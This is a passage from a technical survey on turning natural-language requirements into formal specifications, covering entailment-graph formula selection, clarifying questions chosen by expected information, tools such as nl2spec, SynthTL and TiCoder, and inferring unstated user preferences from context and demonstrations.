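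One step in the example is doubtful. Tokens and approved addresses are also two independent layers, so a service could apparently meet the two-layer rule without client certificates. The statement then wouldn't guarantee T, and a customer who relied on T could be wrong. The card-payment context has a similar weakness, since none of its stated facts mentions client certificates. Acar and Goldweber present both steps as the language model's judgements, and the method can't correct them if they are wrong.

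### How well the method worked

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 safety rules for Amazon Web Services (AWS). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidate formulas for each rule. For 44 rules, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, test deployments on AWS confirmed what each rule should allow, and an expert then judged each method's choice. Majority vote picks the largest group of equivalent candidates. Universal Self-Consistency shows a language model all the candidates and has it choose the most consistent one.

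| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | – |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Same model without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

One rule requires all methods in a "stage", a deployed version of a web interface, to have logging enabled. Let M mean that the stage configures at least one method, and L that every configured method has logging enabled. Four of the ten candidates were equivalent to M → L and three to M ∧ L. The two formulas disagree only about a stage with no configured methods (¬M), which M → L accepts. AWS counts such a stage as a violation because it has no logging configured, so the most common formula was unsafe. The graph method chose M ∧ L because the model rejected the extra case.

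The "without the graph" row comes from an ablation, a test of the method with one part removed. The model judged separately whether each whole candidate entailed the statement, and the program returned the weakest candidate that passed. If every judgement were correct, this would give the same result as the graph. In practice, it was unsafe in 25% of the cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. In three cases, the model accepted a formula but rejected a stronger one that entails it, so at least one of those judgements was wrong.

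Acar and Goldweber conclude that the safety comes from the graph, not just from using a model to judge entailment. But their comparison gives the graph an advantage. In theory, the search starts at False, so the model must first judge whether a whole candidate entails the statement, the same kind of question it faced without the graph. The program they tested skipped this step and assumed that the strongest candidates were sufficient, so with the graph, the model never had to answer the questions that seem hardest for it.

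Twenty cases is also a small sample. A method that was unsafe 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing all 20, so the gap between the graph and Universal Self-Consistency could be luck.

A larger test added two altered versions of each rule, which gave 152 statements with candidates that disagreed. A language model reviewed the graph method's choices and flagged 13 as suspect, and Acar and Goldweber inspected those by hand. In ten cases, no candidate was sufficient. The program should have reported this, but it returned a formula that was too weak because it hadn't checked its starting points. The remaining three were errors by the model that judged the steps.

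Two of those three concerned the same rule, which requires an encryption setting to be "ENABLED". The model accepted a formula that also allowed "enabled", reasoning that the statement didn't mention capital letters. AWS recognizes only "ENABLED", so a configuration could pass the check and run without encryption. The third statement gave a requirement for code written directly into a configuration file, followed by "(Node.js and Python only)". Such code works only in those two languages, but the model took the brackets to limit where the requirement applied. The formula therefore accepted configurations in other languages, such as Java, that can't be deployed. Acar and Goldweber expect that giving the model AWS's technical definitions would prevent all three errors, but they haven't tested this.

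The paper counts the ten cases with no sufficient candidate as abstentions and reports that the method was safe on at least 149 of the 152 statements. But nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model didn't flag, so 149 is actually the maximum. That maximum falls to 139, or 91% of the statements, if we count only the formulas that the program returned.

An automatic check on the same statements counted a choice as unsafe if it was weaker than what the graph method had certified. Majority vote failed on 24% of statements and Universal Self-Consistency on 22%. Joining all the candidates with "and" passed every time, so the check doesn't catch formulas that are far too strict. The expert's comparison is more informative because it also shows that 18 of the graph method's 20 choices were no stricter than they should have been.

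### Can a language model judge each step?

The proof of safety assumes that the language model is sound, meaning that every step it accepts is valid. If the model wrongly rejects a valid step, the result is still safe, but the search stops early, with a formula to enforce that is stricter than necessary or a formula to rely on that guarantees less than it could.

To measure this, Acar and Goldweber replaced the English statement of each of the 20 rules with the expert's formula and had a solver check the 30 steps that the model had accepted. The solver found 22 valid and one invalid, and couldn't decide seven because they depended on facts stated only in English. In the invalid step, the model had considered cloud functions one at a time and missed a configuration with two functions, one that complied with the rule and one that didn't.

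That is 96% of the decided steps, which is encouraging, but there were only 23 of them. Errors can also accumulate over a search. If each accepted step is valid 96% of the time and errors are independent, three accepted steps are all valid about 88% of the time.

The model voted five times on each step, and about 86% of the votes were unanimous. This is weak evidence of soundness, because the same model wrote the candidates and cast all the votes. A misreading at the start could affect every stage. Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because their errors are also correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. With an average correlation of ρ, n judges are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, or about 3.5 for these ten.

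Studies of translated mathematics give some idea of how often models accept wrong formulas, although they test whole formulas rather than the steps between them. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 judge translations of mathematical statements into Lean. Between 9% and 31% of the translations it accepted were wrong, depending on the collection. One theorem had contradictory assumptions, so any conclusion followed from them. Every language-model judge in the comparison accepted it, and only an automatic check of the proof caught the problem. The same kind of error could affect an entailment graph, because a candidate that contradicts the context is trivially sufficient for every statement. Acar and Goldweber's program doesn't check for such contradictions, so it could return a rule that nothing can satisfy.

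Stricter judging can do better. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a Lean translation only if it compiled and models from two companies both graded it at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 translations, a majority of human reviewers agreed with 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. The judges therefore erred towards rejection, as the safety proof requires. However, the second model added little protection, since it accepted nearly 99% of the translations the first had accepted.

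### Requirements in neither the statement nor the context

The proof also assumes that s and ctx faithfully represent the English. If the model's judgements fit some other reading, the results are safe for that reading but may be unsafe for the one the user meant. Even a perfect judge can't account for a wish that appears in neither text, because it judges each step only against those texts.

What goes wrong depends on what the user left out:

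| The user didn't mention | Enforcing φ↓ | Relying on φ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| a further requirement | may violate that requirement | still safe |
| a case where breaking the rule is allowed | safe, but may be too strict | may be wrong in that case |
| a case where breaking the rule is required | does the wrong thing in that case | wrong in that case |

The fire that "always keep the door locked" doesn't mention belongs in the last row if the user wants the door to unlock.

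Such omissions don't appear in the residue. Suppose the payment company also wants the service to refuse any token reported stolen, but never says so. In the card-payment context the residue is empty, so the system has nothing to ask about.

A correct guess by the translator wouldn't help either. Let R be the company's unstated requirement that the service refuse stolen tokens, and suppose the language model includes T ∧ J ∧ R among its candidates. The search then considers weakening this to T ∧ J, which also allows services that accept stolen tokens. Nothing in the statement or the context rules those services out, so a model that judges correctly from those texts will accept the weakening, and the search will drop R. The search will keep R only if someone adds it to the context.

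## What should a system ask, and how much do the answers help?

A payment company that wants its service to refuse stolen tokens has to say so, and a well-chosen question might prompt it to. Most systems that ask questions take the easier approach of finding cases that their candidate formulas treat differently and asking the user to decide them. Answering takes time and attention, so the choice of cases matters.

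### Choosing between three traces

Suppose a building's owner says, "If the fire alarm ever sounds, the exits must always be open." Let x mean that the alarm is sounding and y that the exits are open. A translator has four candidate formulas, with probabilities invented for this example:

| Candidate formula | When the exits must be open | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| F x → G y | from the very start, if the alarm ever sounds | 0.2 |
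| G(x → G y) | from the first alarm onwards | 0.4 |
| G(x → y) | while the alarm is sounding | 0.3 |
| x → G y | always, but only if the alarm is sounding at step 0 | 0.1 |

The formula x → G y is the kind of mistake students make when they leave out a G, but the system can't detect the error.

The system can show the owner one of three traces and ask whether it would be acceptable. In all three, the alarm sounds only at step 1.

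| What the exits do | Formulas that allow it | Chance that the owner accepts | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed at step 0, open from step 1 on | all except F x → G y | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| open at step 1 only | G(x → y) and x → G y | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| never open | x → G y | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all candidates. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The four candidates start with 1.85 bits. A question's expected information is the average amount by which its answer reduces the entropy.

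If the owner accepts the trace in which the exits are open at step 1 only, the probabilities of G(x → y) and x → G y become 0.75 and 0.25, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the owner rejects it, F x → G y and G(x → G y) have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. The average is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.88, so the question gives 1.85 − 0.88 = 0.97 bits. Because each formula determines the answer, this gain also equals −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), where q is the chance that the owner accepts.

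This is the best of the three questions. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, and it comes close to that only when both answers are about equally likely. The trace in which the exits never open is the worst one to ask about first, because the owner will almost certainly reject it. But if the owner accepts exits that are open at step 1 only, asking about the never-open trace then separates the two remaining formulas.

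### When is a question worth asking?

The answer to a question must also improve the system's choice enough to justify the interruption. Suppose every wrong formula causes the same loss, L, and asking a question causes a loss of c. Without asking, the system should choose G(x → G y), which is wrong 60% of the time. If it shows the owner the trace with the exits open at step 1 only, it can choose G(x → y) after an acceptance and G(x → G y) after a rejection. Its choice is then right with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The expected loss from a wrong formula falls from 0.6L to 0.3L, so the question is worth asking if c is less than 0.3L. If a wrong formula takes an hour to rework, that limit is 18 minutes of the owner's time.

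The same rule determines when to stop. One more question would save a further L/3 after a rejection but only L/4 after an acceptance. If the burden of each question is 0.28L, the system should continue only after a rejection.

In practice, different mistakes rarely cause equal losses. Exits that stay shut in a fire are far worse than exits that stand open for no reason. Exits that never close satisfy all four formulas, so the system could leave them open and ask nothing. That is sensible if it wastes only a little heat, but asking is probably better if the building is a shop and open exits let thieves out.

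The calculation also depends on good estimates of how likely users are to want each formula. In the earlier "remove duplicates" example, a model wrote one formula 97% of the time, although a third of users wanted the other. A system that took 97% as its confidence would value a question at 0.03L instead of about 0.33L, and so would fail to ask when it should.

### A formula, a paraphrase, an example or an edit

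The same uncertainty about the fire exits can lead to quite different questions:

| Form | Question to the owner | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| formula | Is G(x → G y) correct? | the owner misreads an operator |
| paraphrase | Must the exits be open when the alarm sounds? | the paraphrase fits several formulas |
| example | The alarm sounds once, and the exits open and then close again. Is that acceptable? | the answer settles only this case |
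| edit | The system translated "must always be open" as G y. Please correct this if necessary. | the owner writes a wrong fragment |

Asking the user to approve a formula resolves every ambiguity at once, but only if the user reads it correctly, and even trained people misread U ("until"). Users need no training to read a paraphrase. However, an owner who wanted G(x → y) and one who wanted G(x → G y) would both say "yes" to the paraphrase in the table, so the answer wouldn't show which formula the owner wanted.

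An example avoids this problem because it contains no "when" or "always" to interpret, and people judge traces better than they write formulas. But a user may reject a trace because of a detail that none of the candidates mentions, and the system will then draw the wrong conclusion. Mendoza and colleagues also note that traces of a complex specification are hard to analyse by hand. An edit requires the most from the user, but it is the only form in the table that lets them supply a meaning that isn't among the system's candidates.

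### Correcting a translation phrase by phrase

Cosler and colleagues designed nl2spec to let users edit parts of a translation. The tool shows its formula together with "sub-translations", which pair phrases from the sentence with pieces of logic. It runs the language model several times, displays the most common translation of each phrase and offers the others in a menu. The user can add, change or delete pairs, and the model then translates the whole sentence again with the user's pairs in its prompt.

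One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The tool produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The expert who wrote the sentence meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where b holds at the same step or the next one. Changing the translation of "b must hold in the next two steps" to b ∨ X b was enough to get the intended formula. Many readers would probably have expected G(a → (X b ∧ X X b)), with b true at both of the next two steps, so a menu of likely guesses could easily have left out what the expert meant.

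Before any edits, Cosler and colleagues' tool produced the expert's formula for 16 of the 36 test sentences (44.4%). After at most three rounds of edits, it did so for 31 (86.1%). Cosler and colleagues made the edits knowing which formula they were aiming for, so 86.1% is roughly what the tool can do for a user who already knows the answer. Some edits also require a good knowledge of logic. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool had produced G(a ∧ b), which requires both to be true all the time. The fix was to translate "b holds as well" as the incomplete formula "→ b".

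A model can still combine correct pieces into an incorrect formula. Three rounds of edits weren't enough to get OpenAI's Codex to translate "Once a happened, b won't happen again" into G(a → X G ¬b). Codex dates from 2022, so current models would probably need fewer edits.

Some questions about bracketing aren't worth asking a user because the possible readings are equivalent. Cosler and colleagues use "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an example of a sentence whose ambiguity an edit can resolve. The two obvious bracketings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), both mean a W b, and a solver could have shown this without the user's help.

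### Checking a tree of small translations

Mendoza and colleagues' tool, SynthTL, uses a program instead of a language model to combine the translated pieces of a specification. The language model repeatedly splits the specification into smaller phrases. Each phrase becomes a node in a tree, with a short formula that uses letters to stand for the phrases below it. For example, "read transaction is in progress and HREADY is high" becomes C ∧ D, where C stands for "HREADY is high" and D for "read transaction is in progress". The user checks each split and each short formula. The program then substitutes the formulas for the letters, so the full formula is correct if all the splits and short formulas are.

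This makes an enormous number of candidates manageable. If a tree has N nodes with m options each, there are mᴺ complete formulas but only m × N pieces to check. Mendoza and colleagues tested SynthTL on three components of a widely used chip bus, whose English descriptions average 449 words. These are the results for the component called the controller:

| | With GPT-3.5 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
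| Candidate specifications | 7.26 × 10¹⁶ | 8.29 × 10⁴ |
| Pieces the user checked | 96 | 92 |
| Formulas the user corrected | 18 | 17 |
| Splits the user corrected | 11 | 12 |

The final tree for GPT-3.5 had 56 nodes. Two options at each node would give 2⁵⁶ candidates, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, so the huge total doesn't necessarily mean that any single phrase was very unclear. GPT-4 produced nearly a trillion times fewer candidates, but the user had almost as much to do. The number of pieces is a much better guide to the user's effort than the number of candidates. The formulas the user corrected for GPT-3.5 were on average 3% as long as the full specification.

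The "user" in these tests had the correct answer available, because other researchers had already formalized the bus protocol. A user without that answer would make mistakes. With an independent 2% chance of misjudging each piece, they would have only about a 14% chance of getting all 96 right.

SynthTL can catch some mistakes by checking its translation against the hardware design. A user may approve several translations of a phrase, and the tool then searches for a combination that the design satisfies. This means fewer questions for the user, but it also lets the design influence its own specification. Suppose the user approves two translations of a phrase, and a faulty design satisfies only the one they didn't intend. The search will return that translation, and the fault will pass as correct behaviour.

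### Asking about outputs

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, spare the user from logic altogether. Their system, TiCoder, has a language model write a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an output. It runs every test on every program. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f).

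A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. If the programs are equally likely to be correct, this score ranks tests in the same order as expected information does. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, and the user answers that it should pass, should fail, or that the case is undefined. The system discards every program that conflicts with the answer and then picks another test.

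Lahiri gives an example in which a user wants the elements that two lists share. In one test, the expected output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] is [2, 2]. A user who says "no" to this test tells the system that the result should contain each element only once, without having to think of that rule.

Fifteen programmers, most of them PhD students, each did three short tasks, one with each of three versions of the system. They saw up to five programs, at most one of them correct, and had to pick the correct one or say that there was none.

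| | No questions | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was the only statistically significant difference in correctness. The differences in time weren't significant, and the questions didn't noticeably slow people down. The percentages are presumably adjusted averages, since 15 people doing one task each can't produce a raw success rate of 84%.

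People did worse when they had to supply outputs, partly because of one test. The task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from the sorted list [1, 2, 4, 6]. Everyone agreed when TiCoder proposed 0, but half wrote 3 when they had to fill in the answer. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. If so, a user's approval depends partly on what the system suggests.

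The study doesn't show how well TiCoder resolves ambiguity. Fakhoury and colleagues introduce the system with a request for a function that recognizes "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", which leaves unclear whether aa_bb_cc should count. The participants got a clearer version that specified two sequences and a single underscore, so they were looking for bugs in code for a task that someone else had defined precisely. The researchers also chose the two tests for each task in advance to eliminate at least one faulty program. In ordinary use, a model may not generate such helpful tests.

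Fakhoury and colleagues also ran larger experiments with a simulated user who always answers correctly. On 427 short programming problems, the share of GPT-4's top-ranked programs that were correct rose from 67% to 82% after one pass-or-fail answer, but only to 84% after five. When the simulated user supplied the correct output instead, the share reached 85% after one answer and 86% after five. A perfect user should therefore supply the output, but the real programmers did better when they only had to judge one. Answers can only select among the programs the model has written, so they could not help with the 13% of problems for which none of its 100 programs was correct.

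### Filling a gap is easier than finding it

TiCoder's questions come from disagreements between programs, so it can't ask about something the request leaves out if every program fills the gap in the same way. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find such gaps by reading. They collected descriptions of machine-learning methods in which an essential detail was missing, unclear or contradictory. In 163 cases, someone had run into the problem when trying to implement or reproduce the method, and the answer was on record. Ma and colleagues created another 497 cases by altering complete descriptions.

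They first measured how much the missing detail matters. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote two full specifications from each flawed description, one using the description alone and one after being told about the gap and given the answer. People judged 50 of these pairs without knowing which version they were reading. A specification counted as ready if a competent programmer could build the intended method from it without guessing. For 20 of the artificial gaps, the model also turned both specifications into code.

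| | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification is ready | 14% | 98% |
| Code runs | 70% | 95% |
| Code passes all tests | 45% | 85% |
| Code follows the intended detail | 30% | 90% |

Ma and colleagues describe the improvements as upper bounds, because the model received the correct answer without having to ask for it. The rise to 98% mostly shows that a model can put a detail it is given where it belongs. The more worrying result is that, without the detail, 70% of the programs ran but only 30% did what the method's inventors intended. A user who only checked that the code ran would often have missed the problem.

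The models rarely found the gaps on their own. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of 13 models, identified the right gap in 16% of the real cases and named an unrelated problem in about two-thirds of them. It succeeded 13.6% of the time when it had to find the gap and write a request for the missing information, compared with 80.6% when Ma and colleagues told it what the gap was.

The 16% somewhat understates the model's ability, because the model could name only one problem per description and had to classify it too. On a sample of 50 cases where it did not have to classify the gap, human judges found that it had identified the right one in 40%. But people given the same sample did substantially better. The model also can't have been finding other, equally serious gaps most of the time, because a review found that the recorded gap was valid and the only main obstacle in 94.5% of cases.

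GPT-5.6-Sol was also poor at judging whether a real description had a gap. It accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions, including one missing a step that changes how a neural network weights its inputs, and rejected 34% of the complete ones. A system that relied on these judgements to decide when to ask would miss many gaps and often ask users unnecessary questions.

### Coding agents that question a client

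*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can get the information they need through conversation. Its 100 tasks are based on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and can ask unlimited questions of a simulated client, a language model that has the full requirements. The agent must then build the software without further help, and succeeds only if the result passes every acceptance test.

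| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| the incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| the request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| the full requirements | 75% | 71% |

Conversation thus recovered about 62% of what GPT-5.6 Luna lost through missing requirements and about 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, with 67%. Some of these large gains probably come from practical details. The acceptance tests depend on exactly how to start the program and what its inputs and outputs look like, which an agent that can't ask may have no way to guess. The agents also had explicit instructions to clarify such details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked without them.

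Agents can also misunderstand a client's explanation, or understand a requirement but implement it incorrectly. Li and colleagues quizzed the agents separately about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agents answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, an agent described the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the corresponding tests.

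The simulated client is better than most real ones. It has every requirement from the start and never loses patience, and a second copy of the same model checks its replies for accuracy. In the freelance conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, and some of those clients may not have known what they wanted until they had seen some of the work, in which case asking more questions at the beginning wouldn't have helped.

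Agents working with real people also have to limit their questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide when to ask often miss necessary questions. An older method, which asks a question wherever sampled programs disagree, asks too many. *CONTRA* filters out unnecessary questions, and with four coding agents it balanced missed and needless questions better than the methods it was compared with.

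### Wrong answers, "undefined" and missing questions

TiCoder assumes every answer is correct. If a user wrongly says that a test should pass, the system discards all the correct programs, and later answers cannot restore them. If the user has a 10% chance of making a mistake on each question, the chance that five answers are all correct is 59%.

A system can allow for wrong answers by lowering a candidate's probability instead of discarding it. Suppose the building's owner answers wrongly 10% of the time and accepts the trace in which the exits are open at step 1 only. The probability of G(x → G y) then falls from 0.40 to about 0.10, rather than to zero as it would if the system trusted every answer, and later answers can raise it again. But the system learns more slowly, because the question now gives 0.51 bits of information on average instead of 0.97. Repeating the question is unlikely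 to help much, because someone who misunderstood it once will probably misunderstand it again.

"Undefined" answers take up the user's time without eliminating any candidate programs. In one of Fakhoury and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring test called a function with an empty list. Eight of 80 programs passed and 11 failed, for a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The score left out the other 61, which crashed. The correct program also crashed on an empty list, so the simulated user answered "undefined". The crashes strongly suggested that the function wasn't meant for empty lists, and a better score would take them into account. If a question would give 0.97 bits when answered but has a 60% chance of getting no usable answer, it gives only about 0.39 bits on average, less than the worst of the three fire-exit questions.

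A user who answers "undefined" may mean that the input will never occur, that any output is fine, or that they don't know. If the input can't occur, the specification should state this as an assumption. If any output is fine, the specification should allow them all. A user who doesn't know may have to ask a colleague, or may not have decided yet. TiCoder's "undefined" is meant for inputs that the function doesn't cover, so it would be better to offer "I don't mind" and "I don't know" as separate answers. Fakhoury and colleagues do recommend letting people skip questions, since a guess can do more harm than no answer.

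Someone who has already checked 90 small formulas may approve the next few without reading them. None of these studies measured how accuracy changes as people get tired. TiCoder's participants answered two test questions per task in a session of about 45 minutes, so we can infer little from their results about a whole day of such work.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when every answer is correct but the intended formula was never among the candidates. Suppose the building's owner wants the exits to stay open after an alarm until the fire brigade gives the all-clear. If a stands for the all-clear, the intended formula is G(x → (y W a)). The system shows a trace in which the exits are open at step 1 only, and the owner rejects it because nobody has given the all-clear. The system then shows a trace in which the exits open at step 1 and stay open, and the owner accepts it. Of the candidates,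 only G(x → G y) fits both answers, so the system selects it with full confidence, although under this formula the exits can never close again after the first alarm.

Only one candidate formula is left, so the system calculates that any further question would give zero bits of information. But it could still show the owner a surprising case that the formula forbids, such as exits closing a month after a false alarm, and ask whether that would be a violation. The owner would probably say no and mention the all-clear.

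## What can context and demonstrations add to the words?

None of the questions about the fire exits mentioned the all-clear, but a translator that knew how buildings usually handle alarms could have guessed that the owner would want to close the exits afterwards. Such guesses rely on context, which includes what most people mean by the words, the state of the user's home or workplace, and what the user has done before.

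### What most people mean

An intent is a good guess if people in this situation often have it and if people who have it would often choose these words. Bayes' rule combines the two. For an intent i, a wording w and a context c,

P(i | w, c) ∝ P(i | c) × P(w | i, c),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives the probabilities.

Suppose 1,000 people want to clean up a list of numbers (the figures here are invented). Of these, 900 want to keep one copy of each number, and 80% of them say "remove duplicates". The other 100 want to drop every number that occurs more than once. Only 20% of them say "remove duplicates", because most realize it could mislead and instead say something like "keep only the numbers that occur once".

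| Intent | People | Say "remove duplicates" | Share of those who say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep one copy of each number | 900 | 720 | 97.3% |
| drop every repeated number | 100 | 20 | 2.7% |

A translator that always picks the likelier intent is right for 97% of the people who use the phrase and wrong for the other 3% (20 people). If those 20 use the phrase again with the same intent, it will be wrong again. More data about how people use the phrase won't help them, because it would only be further evidence that their intent is rare.

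Before a person speaks, the chance that they want to drop every copy of any repeated number is 10%. Hearing them say "remove duplicates" lowers it to under 3%, because someone with that intent would probably have said something else. This inference fails if people don't know that their intent is unusual and so say "remove duplicates" as often as everyone else does. The chance then stays at 10%, and a translator that uses 3% is overconfident that the person wants something else.

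Context can reverse the guess. Suppose the list contains entry numbers for a prize draw that disqualifies anyone who enters twice, so 900 of 1,000 organizers want to drop every repeated number. If people choose their words as before, 180 of those 900 say "remove duplicates", and so do 80 of the other 100. The translator's best guess is now the formula that drops every repeated number, but it is wrong for the 80 who wanted to forgive double entries. Since the guess has only a 180/260, or 69%, probability of being right, the translator should probably ask.

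Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, tested how far such defaults go in simulated homes. An instruction such as "prepare an apple" leaves open whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. A model had to name the preference of one particular user, either from the instruction and the scene alone or with three demonstrations of that user's past behaviour. These are the results for GPT-5.5, which read logs of the actions instead of watching video:

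| Type of preference | Named correctly without demonstrations | With three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| where things go and how to handle them | 82% | 92% |
| the order of tasks | 19% | 78% |

Common sense can help guess where most people keep their food, but not whether a particular person wipes the counter before or after unpacking the shopping. Perception was also an obstacle. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given video, named 58% of the preferences correctly with demonstrations and 23% without.

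Knowing the user's preference mattered more than planning skill in tasks about handling and placing things. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 the preference, its plans needed an average of 0.14 edits to match the user's own plans, which were about 16 actions long. Its plans needed 6.07 edits when it worked directly from demonstrations, and 2.41 when it first stated the preference in words. However, the researchers had already picked out demonstrations that contained the relevant preference, while a household robot would have to find them among months of unrelated activity.

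### An intact vase

Demonstrations take effort, but people also leave evidence of what they want in the places they use. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice tells to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to mention it. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

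Their method considers many possible sets of preferences. For each set θ, it calculates how likely the room's present state s₀ is, by adding up the probabilities of all the histories τ that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ).

It then looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely, and the robot combines them with its instruction. The strength of the evidence depends on what would have happened if Alice didn't care. Suppose that a careful person would have left the vase intact 99% of the time and an indifferent person 30% of the time. If both kinds of people were equally likely, an intact vase raises the probability that Alice is careful from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.30), or 77%. If the vase is in a corner where nobody walks, an indifferent person would also have left it intact, so its condition is almost no evidence that Alice is careful.

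This limitation showed up in one of the tests, all of which took place in small grid worlds. The robot broke the vase, which was on its route but far from Alice's usual one. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered histories in which she would have had to walk past it.

A robot could also protect the vase by leaving everything as it found it, but in another room, a robot that tried to minimize change broke a moving toy train to keep it in one place. Shah and colleagues' robot left the train alone, and in a further test it fetched a battery to keep the train running. It also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because one had disappeared. The state of the room gave the robot little basis for telling whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries.

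In these grid worlds, a program can work through every possible history. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movement, using neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state. From one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the method learned to balance fairly well. It did worse on some simpler tasks. For running backwards, it scored 5,730 points from one snapshot, while a cruder method that only tried to keep the robot's state similar to the snapshot scored 12,443, and a system trained on the actual goal scored 13,361.

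Lindner and colleagues point out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, so its state doesn't show how tidy the owner would like it to be. If several people share the room, its state may be a compromise that none of them wanted. A deliberate arrangement is better evidence of what someone wants. *DegustaBot* (2024) treats a finished table setting as an implicit statement of how someone likes their table, so they don't have to describe it in words.

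Context also helps only if the system looks at it. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave AI agents simple requests in simulated phone environments where they could discover unstated requirements by exploring. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That figure is a poor estimate of performance on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. Stronger models have also come out since.

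### One run to B

Suppose a user shows a robot what to do by driving it to B along a route that stays out of A. Let the demonstration be the finite trace ∅, ∅, {b}. Four formulas fit it, and the other traces in the table show how much they differ:

| Formula | ∅, ∅, {b} (demonstration) | {a}, {b} | ∅, ∅ | {a}, ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F b (reach B) | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |
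| G¬a (avoid A) | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |
| F b ∧ G¬a (both) | satisfied | violated | violated | violated |
| True (anything goes) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Demonstrating the same route again doesn't rule out any more formulas. A run that crosses A on the way to B would rule out G¬a and F b ∧ G¬a, but no acceptable run can rule out True, because every trace satisfies it.

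E. Mark Gold proved a general result about this problem in "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967). He considered a learner that sees examples from an unknown set one at a time and guesses the set after each example. Every member of the set eventually appears. The learner succeeds if its guesses settle permanently on the right set. Gold showed that no learner can succeed for every set in a class that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

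LTL on finite traces defines a class like this. A formula can describe any single trace by specifying each step and where the trace ends, and joining such formulas with "or" can describe any finite set of traces. The formula True allows infinitely many traces.

The proof supposes that a learner can learn every finite set of traces, then constructs a series of examples that prevents it from settling on True. The series repeats one trace until the learner guesses the formula that allows only that trace, which it must eventually do. The series then adds a second trace and repeats both until the learner guesses the formula that allows exactly those two, and continues in this way through all possible traces. Since every trace eventually appears, this is a proper series of examples for True, but the learner never stops changing its guess. If a learner instead guesses True from the start, no example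 of acceptable behaviour will ever correct it.

Negative examples remove the obstacle. If every trace is labeled acceptable or unacceptable, the learner can list all formulas and always guess the first one that fits the labels so far. Each wrong formula earlier in the list disagrees with the right one about some trace, and the learner discards it when that trace appears. Only finitely many formulas come before the right one, so the guesses eventually settle on it.

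Restricting the set of possible formulas can also be enough. Suppose the user's intent must be one of the four in the table. The learner should guess the strongest formula that fits, which is F b ∧ G¬a after the demonstration. If the user only wants the robot to reach B, a run that crosses A will eventually appear, and the learner can then switch to F b. The same approach works for any finite list of non-equivalent formulas, as long as the learner never picks a formula when a strictly stronger one also fits.

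However, Gold's learner receives an endless supply of examples, while a robot may get only one or two. A user who avoids A only because it is out of the way may never demonstrate a route through it. The robot would then keep treating A as forbidden, with no example to show that this is wrong.

### Constructing the missing failures

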